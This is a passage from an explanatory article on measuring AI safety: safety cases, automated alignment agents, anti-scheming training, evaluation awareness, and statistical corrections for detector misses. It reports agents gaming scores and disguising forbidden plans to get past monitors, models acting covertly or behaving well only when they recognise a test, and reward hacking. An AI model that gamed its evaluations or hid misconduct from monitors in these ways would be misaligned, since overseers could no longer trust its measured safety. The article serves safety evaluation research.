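OpenAI adopted this principle in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines it published in September 2026. A *safety case* is a structured, evidence-based argument that something is safe, of the kind already used in aviation and nuclear power. The guidelines set out what a safety case should cover before a company continues reinforcement learning on a frontier model. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends hiding the model's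 step-by-step reasoning from automated graders. The company also recommends checking training tasks for flaws that would reward a model for hacking, penalising attempts to exploit the test environment, and tracking whether models recognise when they are being tested.

These recommendations complement each other. A grader can penalise only the hacks it detects, so training may favour the ones it misses. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning has a better chance of finding those if the grader has never had access to that reasoning.

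Developers can accidentally break the rule against grading a model's reasoning during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside reviewer's discussion of OpenAI's disclosure that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. The case still shows that a stated policy does not establish what happened in a training run, so an outsider would want records of what each grader received.

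Hiding the reasoning from graders also removes only one source of pressure on it. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two others, a model's ability to reason without writing anything down and its ability to control what it writes. Better basic training and some changes in model design improved models' ability to reason without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but concludes that monitoring through written reasoning will get harder as models become more capable.

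OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published eight days later, says the company has introduced safety cases and evaluates how well it can monitor a model during training and before deployment. The company also monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools. Zvi, who generally welcomed the September guidelines, wanted them to treat an attempted violation as an incident even if something stopped it.

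### Automated searches for safety fixes

A flaw in a safety score matters more when AI agents search for ways to improve the score, because they can try hundreds of training methods in a few days. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) introduced an agent that reduced measured failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tried this approach on ten kinds of failure.

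For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). The agents could see each other's scores and build on each other's methods.

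The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63%, but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on the third, its overall score is zero. An agent therefore can't get a high score by fixing one benchmark and neglecting the rest. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following.

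| Failure | Share of the gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% |
| Deception | 82% |
| Obeying instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Complying with jailbreaks | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power-seeking | 41% |
| Unsupported claims | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy | 26% |

These figures are somewhat too high, because each is the best of many noisy results. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of about three percentage points, the highest score would be about eight points above their true level. The noise also complicates the comparison with 28 human safety researchers, whose ideas the agents beat on all seven failures they attempted. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the humans closed 20%. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the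 agents could revise theirs repeatedly, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as direct.

The 96% figure for reward hacking is weak evidence of whether a much larger model would cheat on coding tasks during its own training. The target model had only about two billion parameters, and the study defines reward hacking broadly, as exploiting a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants.

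### Tests that the agents could not see

The agents knew the names of the benchmarks they were optimising but never saw the test questions. For each failure, the researchers kept one more benchmark secret as a reserved metric. The agents' instructions did not mention it, and the operating system blocked access to its data. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the reserved metric for all ten failures.

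The researchers then used the secret benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so it was no longer a fully independent check on that method. They ran the further tests with Petri, a tool in which an AI model plays out adversarial scenarios with the model under test. The chosen methods reduced misbehaviour for almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns, and kept their benefits on models up to 4.7 times larger.

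A further experiment is relevant to chat-only scores. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the improvement did not generalise, but a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have thought the safety intervention had succeeded.

The conversations in the broader set of tests last at most five turns, much shorter than the tasks on which OpenAI's long-running model failed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some failures may appear only in agent work lasting days, and that they didn't test whether the improvements persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

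### Whether the agents exploited the score

Some agents tried to cheat. Before each training run, one monitor read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. A second monitor checked that the agent's written description matched its code. After the runs, another monitor read all 1,601 records of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and found cheating in 39 (2.4%).

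In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewing monitor. Some cases fell into more than one group. One lucky resubmission reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but its method was already effective. The researchers excluded all 39 cases from their reported results.

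The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, so estimating the true rate requires knowing what share the monitor caught. If it caught half of the attempts, about 4.9% of the runs involved cheating. The final reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, and might share their blind spots. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the tests or the scoring.

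Honest agents can produce misleading results too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. In the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues answered that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works in their study. But people chose the benchmarks, and a benchmark can omit the situations in which a model fails. The current version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, omits that phrase, no longer has "reliably" in its title, and says the methods "largely" preserve other abilities.

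In a last experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid all ten failures. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. But the agent was optimising the Petri score itself, so the 65% is weaker evidence of a real improvement than the smaller models' Petri results, because the agents had developed the training methods for those models without using the Petri score.

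## Anti-scheming training and models that recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it expects a check will pass every test it recognises. This is a particular problem when testing for *scheming*, which means secretly pursuing goals the model's developers didn't intend, because a scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever it thinks it is being watched. Training against scheming can therefore lower the measured rate either by improving the model's conduct or by making the model better at noticing tests.

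### The Apollo–OpenAI study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). Nobody can observe a secret goal directly, so the researchers counted *covert actions*, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Examples include secretly breaking a rule and doing badly on a test on purpose.

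Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o4-mini with *deliberative alignment*, which teaches a model to reason about a written set of rules before it acts. The rules forbade covert actions and strategic deception. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, made very different from the training tasks so that a model couldn't pass by repeating what it had practised. The rate of covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

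A covert action is only a proxy for scheming, since a model can hide a mistake without having any long-term goal. The paper also leaves out the hardest case, a model that already has its own goals and pretends to share its developers' goals during training.

### Better conduct or better recognition

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, and did so more often after the training. This makes the thirtyfold reduction hard to interpret. Comparing runs with and without such mentions wouldn't resolve this, because the most obvious tests may also be the ones where the model would have behaved well anyway.

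The researchers therefore kept the task the same and changed whether the model's reasoning treated the situation as a test. Covert actions became rarer when the reasoning treated it as a test and more common when it didn't, so recognising a test was a cause of the model's good behaviour.

How much of the fall this explains depends on how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour then changes. Write *a* for the share of runs in which the reasoning treats the situation as a test, *t* for the covert-action rate in those runs, and *u* for the rate in the others. The overall rate is

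rate = a × t + (1 − a) × u

To illustrate with invented values, let t be 5% and u be 15%. If the model recognises a fifth of the tests before training, the overall rate is 13%, the same as o3's. If training only raises recognition to three fifths, the rate falls to 9%. Recognition would then account for 4 of the 12.6 percentage points by which o3's rate fell. Even if the model recognised every test, the rate would fall only to 5%, so something else would have to explain the further fall to 0.4%.

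Schoen and colleagues concluded only that they could not rule out that recognition drove part of the reduction. Their check shows the direction of the effect but not exactly how much of the reduction came from recognition, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Such a run would count as unaware, and any good behaviour in it would look like a real improvement. Editing the reasoning also measures how the model behaves when the text mentions a test, which may differ from how it behaves when it recognises one by itself.

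Other kinds of training can also raise a model's awareness that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed during reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities, and Anthropic's report that stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over its training. A developer who compares an early and a late version of a model may therefore see misbehaviour fall because the later version is more aware of being tested, even if the safety training achieved nothing.

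### Counting what models say about tests

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions being tested. Another model usually reads the transcripts and flags such remarks.

A count of how often a model suspects a test needs a baseline from ordinary use, because models sometimes suspect a test when there is none. Anthropic found that during training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wondered whether it was in a test when it was stuck on a task, such as querying an empty database or proving a false theorem. Real users have broken databases too, so the same suspicion could arise in ordinary use. If a model suspects a test equally often in tests and in real use, and acts on the suspicion in the same way, the test results can still represent real use.

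The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares how often Beam mentions tests in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rate was consistent with the rate in deployment on every evaluation except the jailbreak test. This comparison is a useful check on whether the tests look contrived, and it suggests that the jailbreak results deserve less trust than the others. The developers add that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

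If a model doesn't mention that it is being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. Li and colleagues report that models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of them. Training that penalises such remarks may also remove them without removing the recognition, as can happen with penalties for flagged reasoning.

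### Asking models to tell tests from real use

A second method is to ask the model directly whether a transcript came from a test. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models on a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They assembled 20 versions of the question, four of them from an earlier study, and chose up to five for each model, because wording that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another.

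AUROC summarises the answers as the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

Asking a model about tests may make it more suspicious. AUROC depends only on how transcripts are ranked, so it corrects for this if the question raises suspicion equally for test and real transcripts, but not if the question mainly makes ambiguous real conversations look like tests.

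The choice of real transcripts used for comparison also affects the results. Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's real conversations. On average, the judges called Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts tests 41% of the time, the lowest rate, compared with 53% for a GPT model's and 60% for a Gemini model's. Since all the conversations were real, the differences came from who wrote the replies and what users had asked, and further checks pointed mainly to writing style. A tester who compares one model's test transcripts with another model's real ones may therefore be partly measuring whether the judge can tell the two models apart.

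Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on awareness, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Counting how often the model remarks that it is being tested gives a lower limit. The true level should lie between the two if the model answers honestly, but neither this study nor earlier ones tested whether it does.

The two methods also measure different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A model may be able to recognise a test, may mention it, and may change its behaviour because of it. Any one of these can occur without the others, and only the change in behaviour makes a safety score wrong.

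### The UK AI Security Institute's case study

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants inside an AI company. They used both methods to check whether the tests were realistic.

The tests ran on Petri, with Sonnet 4.5 playing the user and supplying the tools' outputs. The institute found that Petri alone often produced unrealistic scenes, with suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake outputs, so the researchers built a closer imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by studying the requests the real program sends.

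To find out what made a test recognisable, they compared three sets of transcripts:

| Transcripts | Task | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| The institute's own use of Claude Code | Ordinary | Real |
| The same kinds of task, rerun in the simulator | Ordinary | Simulated |
| Sabotage tests | High-stakes research | Simulated |

If models can tell the first two sets apart, they are recognising the test from the simulator. If they can only pick out the third set, they are recognising it from the task.

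The simulator's transcripts were hard for models to tell from real ones. When models compared a real and a simulated transcript of ordinary work, the best, the Opus 4.5 preview, identified the simulation 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance. The two sets may still be distinguishable, since a model that is reliably wrong is responding to some difference between them, but in the wrong direction. The real transcripts also all came from Sonnet 4.5, so differences in writing style may have affected the result.

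The Claude models could still pick out the sabotage tests, often citing how unusually sensitive and high-stakes the situation was. Better simulation can't easily remove this clue. Few people currently give an AI model an opportunity to sabotage safety research, so a model that gets one has good reason to suspect a test. The problem would shrink if companies began using models for safety research every day, because the same suspicion would then arise in real use.

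The institute found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a few runs, and human reviewers judged every flagged run they checked to be a false alarm. Souly and colleagues warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught, and their tests would miss that.

The preview of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned this, but the institute couldn't see its full reasoning, so its rate can't be compared with the others.

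These percentages also depend on how the researchers combine results, as they do in attack tests with repeated tries. When a model refuses or says it suspects a test, the simulating model can rewind the conversation and try another approach, so one test may contain several branches. Counting only the last branch gives a lower rate, because the simulating model has often rewound past the remarks about being tested. Souly and colleagues therefore separately define a rate for the last branch, a rate for any branch and an average over all branches.

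### When the measures point in opposite directions

The institute later tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published the institute's summary in the model's system card, the document released with a model that describes how it was tested.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of a pair of transcripts | 62% | 72% | 80% |
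| Recognises a single transcript as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The last two rows suggest that the newest model was the most aware of tests, although the first row alone would suggest that it was the least aware. Anthropic's own investigation supports the former reading. It found high rates of awareness that the model didn't express, and fewer unprompted remarks than in other recent models. The count of remarks is the easiest of these numbers to collect, but it fell while awareness appeared to rise.

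The third row is hard to interpret by itself, because the summary doesn't give the share of real transcripts that each model wrongly called tests. A model that calls everything a test would score 100%. The pairwise figures don't have this weakness, since the model has to choose one of the two.

Sonnet 4.5's rate of remarks is also much lower here than in the case study, although the same institute ran both sets of tests. The institute may have used a different mix of scenarios or counted branches differently. Such rates are useful for comparing models only within one set of tests.

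### The evaluator that declined to give an assessment

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. The evaluator was Apollo Research, and the source is the same Opus 4.6 system card.

Apollo received two early versions of the model, on 24 and 26 January 2026. In the summary it co-wrote for the card, Apollo reports that it saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but did see "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness". It gave no formal assessment because it believed it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would have taken significant time to develop. According to the summary, the tests should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

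Apollo's decision therefore reflected a lack of time as well as the model's awareness of being tested. It could have published the result as "no egregious misalignment found", which would have been accurate and sounded reassuring. By declining, it kept readers from treating the result as clean when the model had recognised the test.

Apollo's account seems to conflict with that of the institute, which found that the same model mentioned tests in only 2.3% of interactions. Both can be right, because the two organisations used different scenarios and possibly different early versions of the model. Whether a model mentions a test depends heavily on the test, so a low rate in one organisation's scenarios doesn't show that another's results are valid.

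### Tests built from real conversations

Testers can avoid many of the clues by starting from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying information.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
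3. Let the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and estimate how common each known kind is.
5. After release, measure the same behaviours in real traffic and compare them with the forecast.

The last step is unusual, and it is valuable because it lets OpenAI check whether its test was wrong. The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The models suspected they were being tested about as often as they did in production, and much less often than in traditional tests.

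When the measured rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where OpenAI could also use its older test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%. The forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

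The simulation did not clearly beat the simplest forecast, which is that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did better in the categories where rates really changed, where it was closer in 8 of 11. A company most needs a forecast for those categories, but it can't know beforehand which ones they will be.

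The largest error was for a form of reward hacking that the researchers call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of their large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in the tools available to the model. If the simulation had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Simulating tools accurately is therefore the main obstacle to using this method for agents, whose work consists largely of tool use.

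The forecast and the check also use the same grader. If it misses half of all deceptive replies both before and after release, both measured rates will be half the true rates, and the forecast can still look accurate. The comparison tests whether behaviour in the simulation matches behaviour in production, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour the grader misses.

Tests built from real conversations also have limited coverage. The main study excluded business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files, and a random sample of chats contains almost no opportunities to sabotage safety research. Such tests are good at measuring everyday misbehaviour, but testing for rare and severe misbehaviour still requires invented scenarios like the institute's, which models more easily recognise as tests.

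Outsiders can use a weaker form of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and still got informative forecasts. However, Li and colleagues found that the original model's style remained detectable even after they replaced the last nine messages of a conversation, so a new model may be reading a conversation that is visibly not its own.

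### The argument that good behaviour cannot prove alignment

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, February 2026) argues that no amount of good behaviour in tests can establish that a model is aligned. It treats this as a problem of *identifiability*, which is whether data can single out one explanation among several.

Let θ stand for a complete account of how a model would behave in every situation. A set of tests E produces data D, and each θ gives every possible D a probability. The argument makes three assumptions:

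- testers observe the model in only a finite set of situations;
- the model can make its behaviour depend on clues that distinguish tests from real use;
- there are two accounts, θ and θ′, that agree in every tested situation and differ somewhere else.

Because the two accounts agree in every situation that the tests cover, they give all possible test data the same probability:

P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every D

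No rule that uses only D can then do better than guessing which account is true. For example, the model might be safe everywhere under one account and safe only in tests under the other.

A simulated example shows how much failure rates can differ between tests and real use. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails surround the bridge in every test layout, but only half the time in real use. One agent was robust, while another took a risky shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Both failed in about 0.01% of 100,000 test runs. In real use, the robust agent failed in 0.02% of runs and the other in 48%.

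The first assumption holds for every real test. The second is plausible for modern language models, given how well they recognise tests when asked. The argument depends mostly on the third, which nearly contains the conclusion, because tests can't separate two accounts that agree on everything the tests can show. Bridge tests have the same limit, since testing a bridge under a thousand loads doesn't rule out failure under the next one. Evaluation awareness adds a reason why the untested cases might differ systematically from the tested ones.

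The theorem concerns certainty and doesn't establish how probable the bad account is. People usually choose among explanations that fit the same data by judging which is more plausible. Santos-Grueiro anticipates the reply that training favours simple behaviour over conditional behaviour. He trained a small Llama model to output one label when told in its instructions that it was in a test and another when told that it was in use. About 1,500 examples were enough for the model to give the correct label every time on new questions.

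This proves that such a model can exist, but it is weak evidence about whether one would arise by accident, because the training explicitly rewarded the conditional behaviour. The behaviour was also brittle. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (16%) and gave no valid label in two thirds of cases. A tester who had reworded the instructions would have seen at once that something was wrong, so although Santos-Grueiro treats the result as further reason to distrust tests, it is at least as good a reason to vary them.

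### What an unrecognisable test can show

The main reply is that a model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it can tell them apart from real use. In the guardrail example, the second agent would have failed about half of the layouts if the testers had drawn them from real use.

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit of this kind himself. Let R be the regime (test or real use), Z everything the model can observe, and V the largest possible difference between the two regimes in the probability of any behaviour. Then

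V ≤ √(2 × I(Z; R))

where I(Z; R) is the mutual information between what the model observes and the regime. If the observations reveal nothing about the regime, V is zero, and behaviour in tests has the same probabilities as behaviour in use.

The same assumption gives a simpler limit of 2A − 1 on the difference. Here, A is the best possible accuracy at telling tests from real cases using only what the model observes, when there are equal numbers of each.

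| Best possible accuracy | Largest possible difference in a violation rate |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 percentage points |
| 51% | 2 points |
| 55% | 10 points |
| 80% | 60 points |

These are limits, so a model that recognises 80% of tests may still behave the same way everywhere. A model's measured accuracy may also be lower than the best possible accuracy, in which case the true limit is looser than the one in the table.

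If a model can't recognise tests and would misbehave in 1% of real cases, 300 independent and equally realistic tests have about a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The reply is therefore sound for common misbehaviour. It is less reassuring about rare, severe harm, because a model that can tell tests from real use with only 51% accuracy could pass every test and still misbehave in 2% of real cases, which is 20,000 a day if it has a million conversations daily.

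### Reading and changing internal activations

Santos-Grueiro recommends adding evidence from inside the model, since two models that behave identically in tests may still compute their answers differently. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (August 2026) tested how well one method of gathering such evidence works for evaluation awareness, using six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

They first looked for a sign of test awareness in the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether they suggested a test or a real user, and the average difference in activations gave a direction. They then measured how far the activations for other prompts pointed along it. At the best layer in each model, this measure distinguished honesty-test prompts from real conversations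 with an AUROC above 0.7. That figure somewhat overstates the method's performance because it comes from the best of many layers, and at several layers the method did worse than chance. The two kinds of prompt also differed in topic and style, and the direction may merely reflect those differences, although the matched pairs make this less likely.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. The researchers collected 3,000 responses per model and had GPT-5.4 score each from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model adapts its behaviour strategically). In every model, at least 93.9% of responses scored 0. The internal signal poorly predicted which prompts would produce a remark about testing, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six models, a random direction predicted this at least as well.

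Heidari and colleagues then changed the activations in four of the models as they wrote. Pushing the activations towards the "test" side raised the average score by about 0.2 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. The signal can therefore cause a model to talk about tests, even though it doesn't predict when the model will do so unprompted. Pushing the other way did not consistently lower the score, which was already close to zero.

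The useful experiment for a safety test is to push the model towards believing it is in real use and see whether it misbehaves more. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Anthropic's, in which changing signals related to test recognition altered safety-relevant behaviour. If violations rise, the original score was probably too good. If they don't, the result is harder to interpret, because the researchers may have changed the wrong signal, and strong changes can damage the model. One of Heidari and colleagues' models returned empty responses at some settings.

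The method also requires access to the model's internals. Usually only the developer has this access to the most capable closed models, so outside evaluators must rely on the developer's measurements or on the model's outputs.

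## How to estimate what a metric misses

Many safety metrics count only what a detector or test caught. A company can estimate the rest by examining a small part of what got through.

### Sampling unflagged conversations

In the earlier example, a chatbot company's filter flagged 4,995 conversations in one month and about 3,000 in the next. The roughly 997,000 conversations that the filter passed in the second month contain about 500 violations if half of the scam-writing stopped, or about 3,000 if users learned to evade the filter. To find out which happened, the company can have people read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations. They should find about 5 violations in the first case and about 30 in the second.

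These numbers will vary by chance, but if the company treats 15 or more findings as evidence of evasion, it will draw the wrong conclusion less than 0.1% of the time, whichever explanation is true. A sample of 1,000 would be too small, because a single finding would fit both explanations.

Readers' mistakes affect the estimate more than chance does. If readers wrongly label one harmless conversation in 1,000 as a scam, they add about ten false scams to the sample, which raises the expected count from 5 to 15. A second person should therefore check every conversation labeled as a scam.

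A sample with no violations doesn't prove that there are none. If a share p of unflagged conversations are violations, the chance that n random ones include none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a clean sample of n conversations gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n. With 10,000 conversations, the limit is 0.03%, or about 300 missed violations per million unflagged conversations. To show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one conversation in a million, reviewers would have to read about three million without finding it. Random sampling therefore works well for scams but badly for very rare requests, such as help with a biological weapon.

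### Sampling more where violations are likely

Suppose users have evaded the filter, and most of the 3,000 missed violations have fairly high scores. The company can find more violations for the same effort by reading more of the conversations that almost triggered the filter. It then weights each violation it finds by the number of conversations that violation represents.

| | Fairly high scores | Low scores |
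|---|---|---|
| Unflagged conversations | 50,000 | 947,000 |
| Missed violations | 2,400 | 600 |
| Conversations read | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations found, on average | 240 | 3.2 |
| Conversations that each one read represents | 10 | 189.4 |
| Estimated violations | 2,400 | 600 |

The estimate is still 3,000 on average, but its standard error falls from about 550 to about 370. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where each violation found represents 189 in the estimate. The company can't skip that group, because users who learn to get low scores end up there.

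*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. Every day, the system samples content that users saw, favouring items with many views and high risk scores. With the same number of labels, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples weighted by views alone. Every item has some chance of being selected, and the estimate is weighted to correct for the unequal chances, so less accurate risk scores make it less precise but not systematically wrong.

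At Pinterest, a language model labels most of the sample, and staff check its labels against those of experts. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can typically detect a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% in a category's prevalence. Prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a count of reports would have been a poor substitute. Pinterest keeps the prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with those of other platforms.

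### Correcting a flag rate

A company that knows its filter's error rates can also work backwards from the number of flags. Dividing the flag-count formula by the number of conversations and solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is. For the filter's first month, the flag rate is 0.4995%, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 99.9%, so the formula gives 0.003995/0.799 = 0.5%, which is the true prevalence.

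If users then evade the filter, the flag rate falls to 0.2995% and sensitivity to 40%. The formula still gives 0.5% if the company uses the new sensitivity, but with the old one it gives 0.25%, and the company would announce that scam-writing had halved. Publishing that figure is arguably worse than publishing the raw count, because readers will assume a corrected figure measures the harm itself.

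The company therefore has to measure sensitivity again after every intervention, which it can do using the random sample of unflagged conversations. Reviewers confirm 2,000 violations among the flags and estimate 3,000 among the rest, so the filter catches 40%. These counts also give the prevalence, so the correction adds nothing for that month. It saves work if the company can apply the new error rates to many other counts, such as daily figures, while the filter and users' behaviour stay the same.

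Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction when an AI model judges test responses. They also show how to calculate its uncertainty. Write f for the flag rate among n items, π for the estimated prevalence, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, estimated from m₁ violations and m₀ harmless items that people have labelled. The variance of the estimate is approximately

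[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − π)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + π² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

For a rare behaviour, π² is tiny and (1 − π)² is almost 1, so most of the uncertainty usually comes from specificity. If the company estimates the filter's specificity from 1,000 harmless conversations, the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, a quarter of the prevalence it is trying to measure. With 100,000 harmless conversations and 1,000 violations, the standard error is about 0.02 points.

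Too few labels can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommenders that sometimes suggest items outside a catalogue, had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

The correction also fails if a detector catches nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied the authors' company's AI agent for ordering food and drinks. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The gate flagged nothing, so its sensitivity was zero and its specificity was perfect, and the formula gives 0/0. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but its notes had no effect on the gate, which failed a conversation only for crashes, missing replies and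 a few fixed checks. Sensitivity therefore depends on every step between a violation and the published number, not only on whether a model notices the violation.

### When a correction reverses the result

Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison between them less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with biology questions that have known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two AI judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, those gaps grew to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded the true difference.

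The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. The judges' J was only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's answers, and 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

An alternative, PPI++, starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine the average. If the judge is poor, the method relies mostly on the human labels. In Fiedler's test, PPI++ put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 14 to 15 points, roughly three times the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between the models.

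### Planting known violations

A company can measure sensitivity directly by adding test violations to its traffic and counting how many the filter flags. If it plants 200 scam requests and the filter flags 80, its sensitivity for that kind of request is about 40%, with a 95% range of roughly 33% to 47%. The company can measure specificity the same way by planting harmless conversations. It has to subtract all planted conversations from its published counts.

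Planting is most useful for rare behaviours, because testers don't have to wait for them to appear. It also tests the whole process if the reviewers don't know which cases are planted. But the result applies only to the kinds of violation that testers thought of. If they plant last year's scam phrases, the filter may catch 95% of them and miss most of this year's. Recent violations from the random sample and testers who haven't seen the filter's rules are both good sources of new test cases. If engineers use the planted cases to improve the filter, later tests with those cases will overstate its sensitivity.

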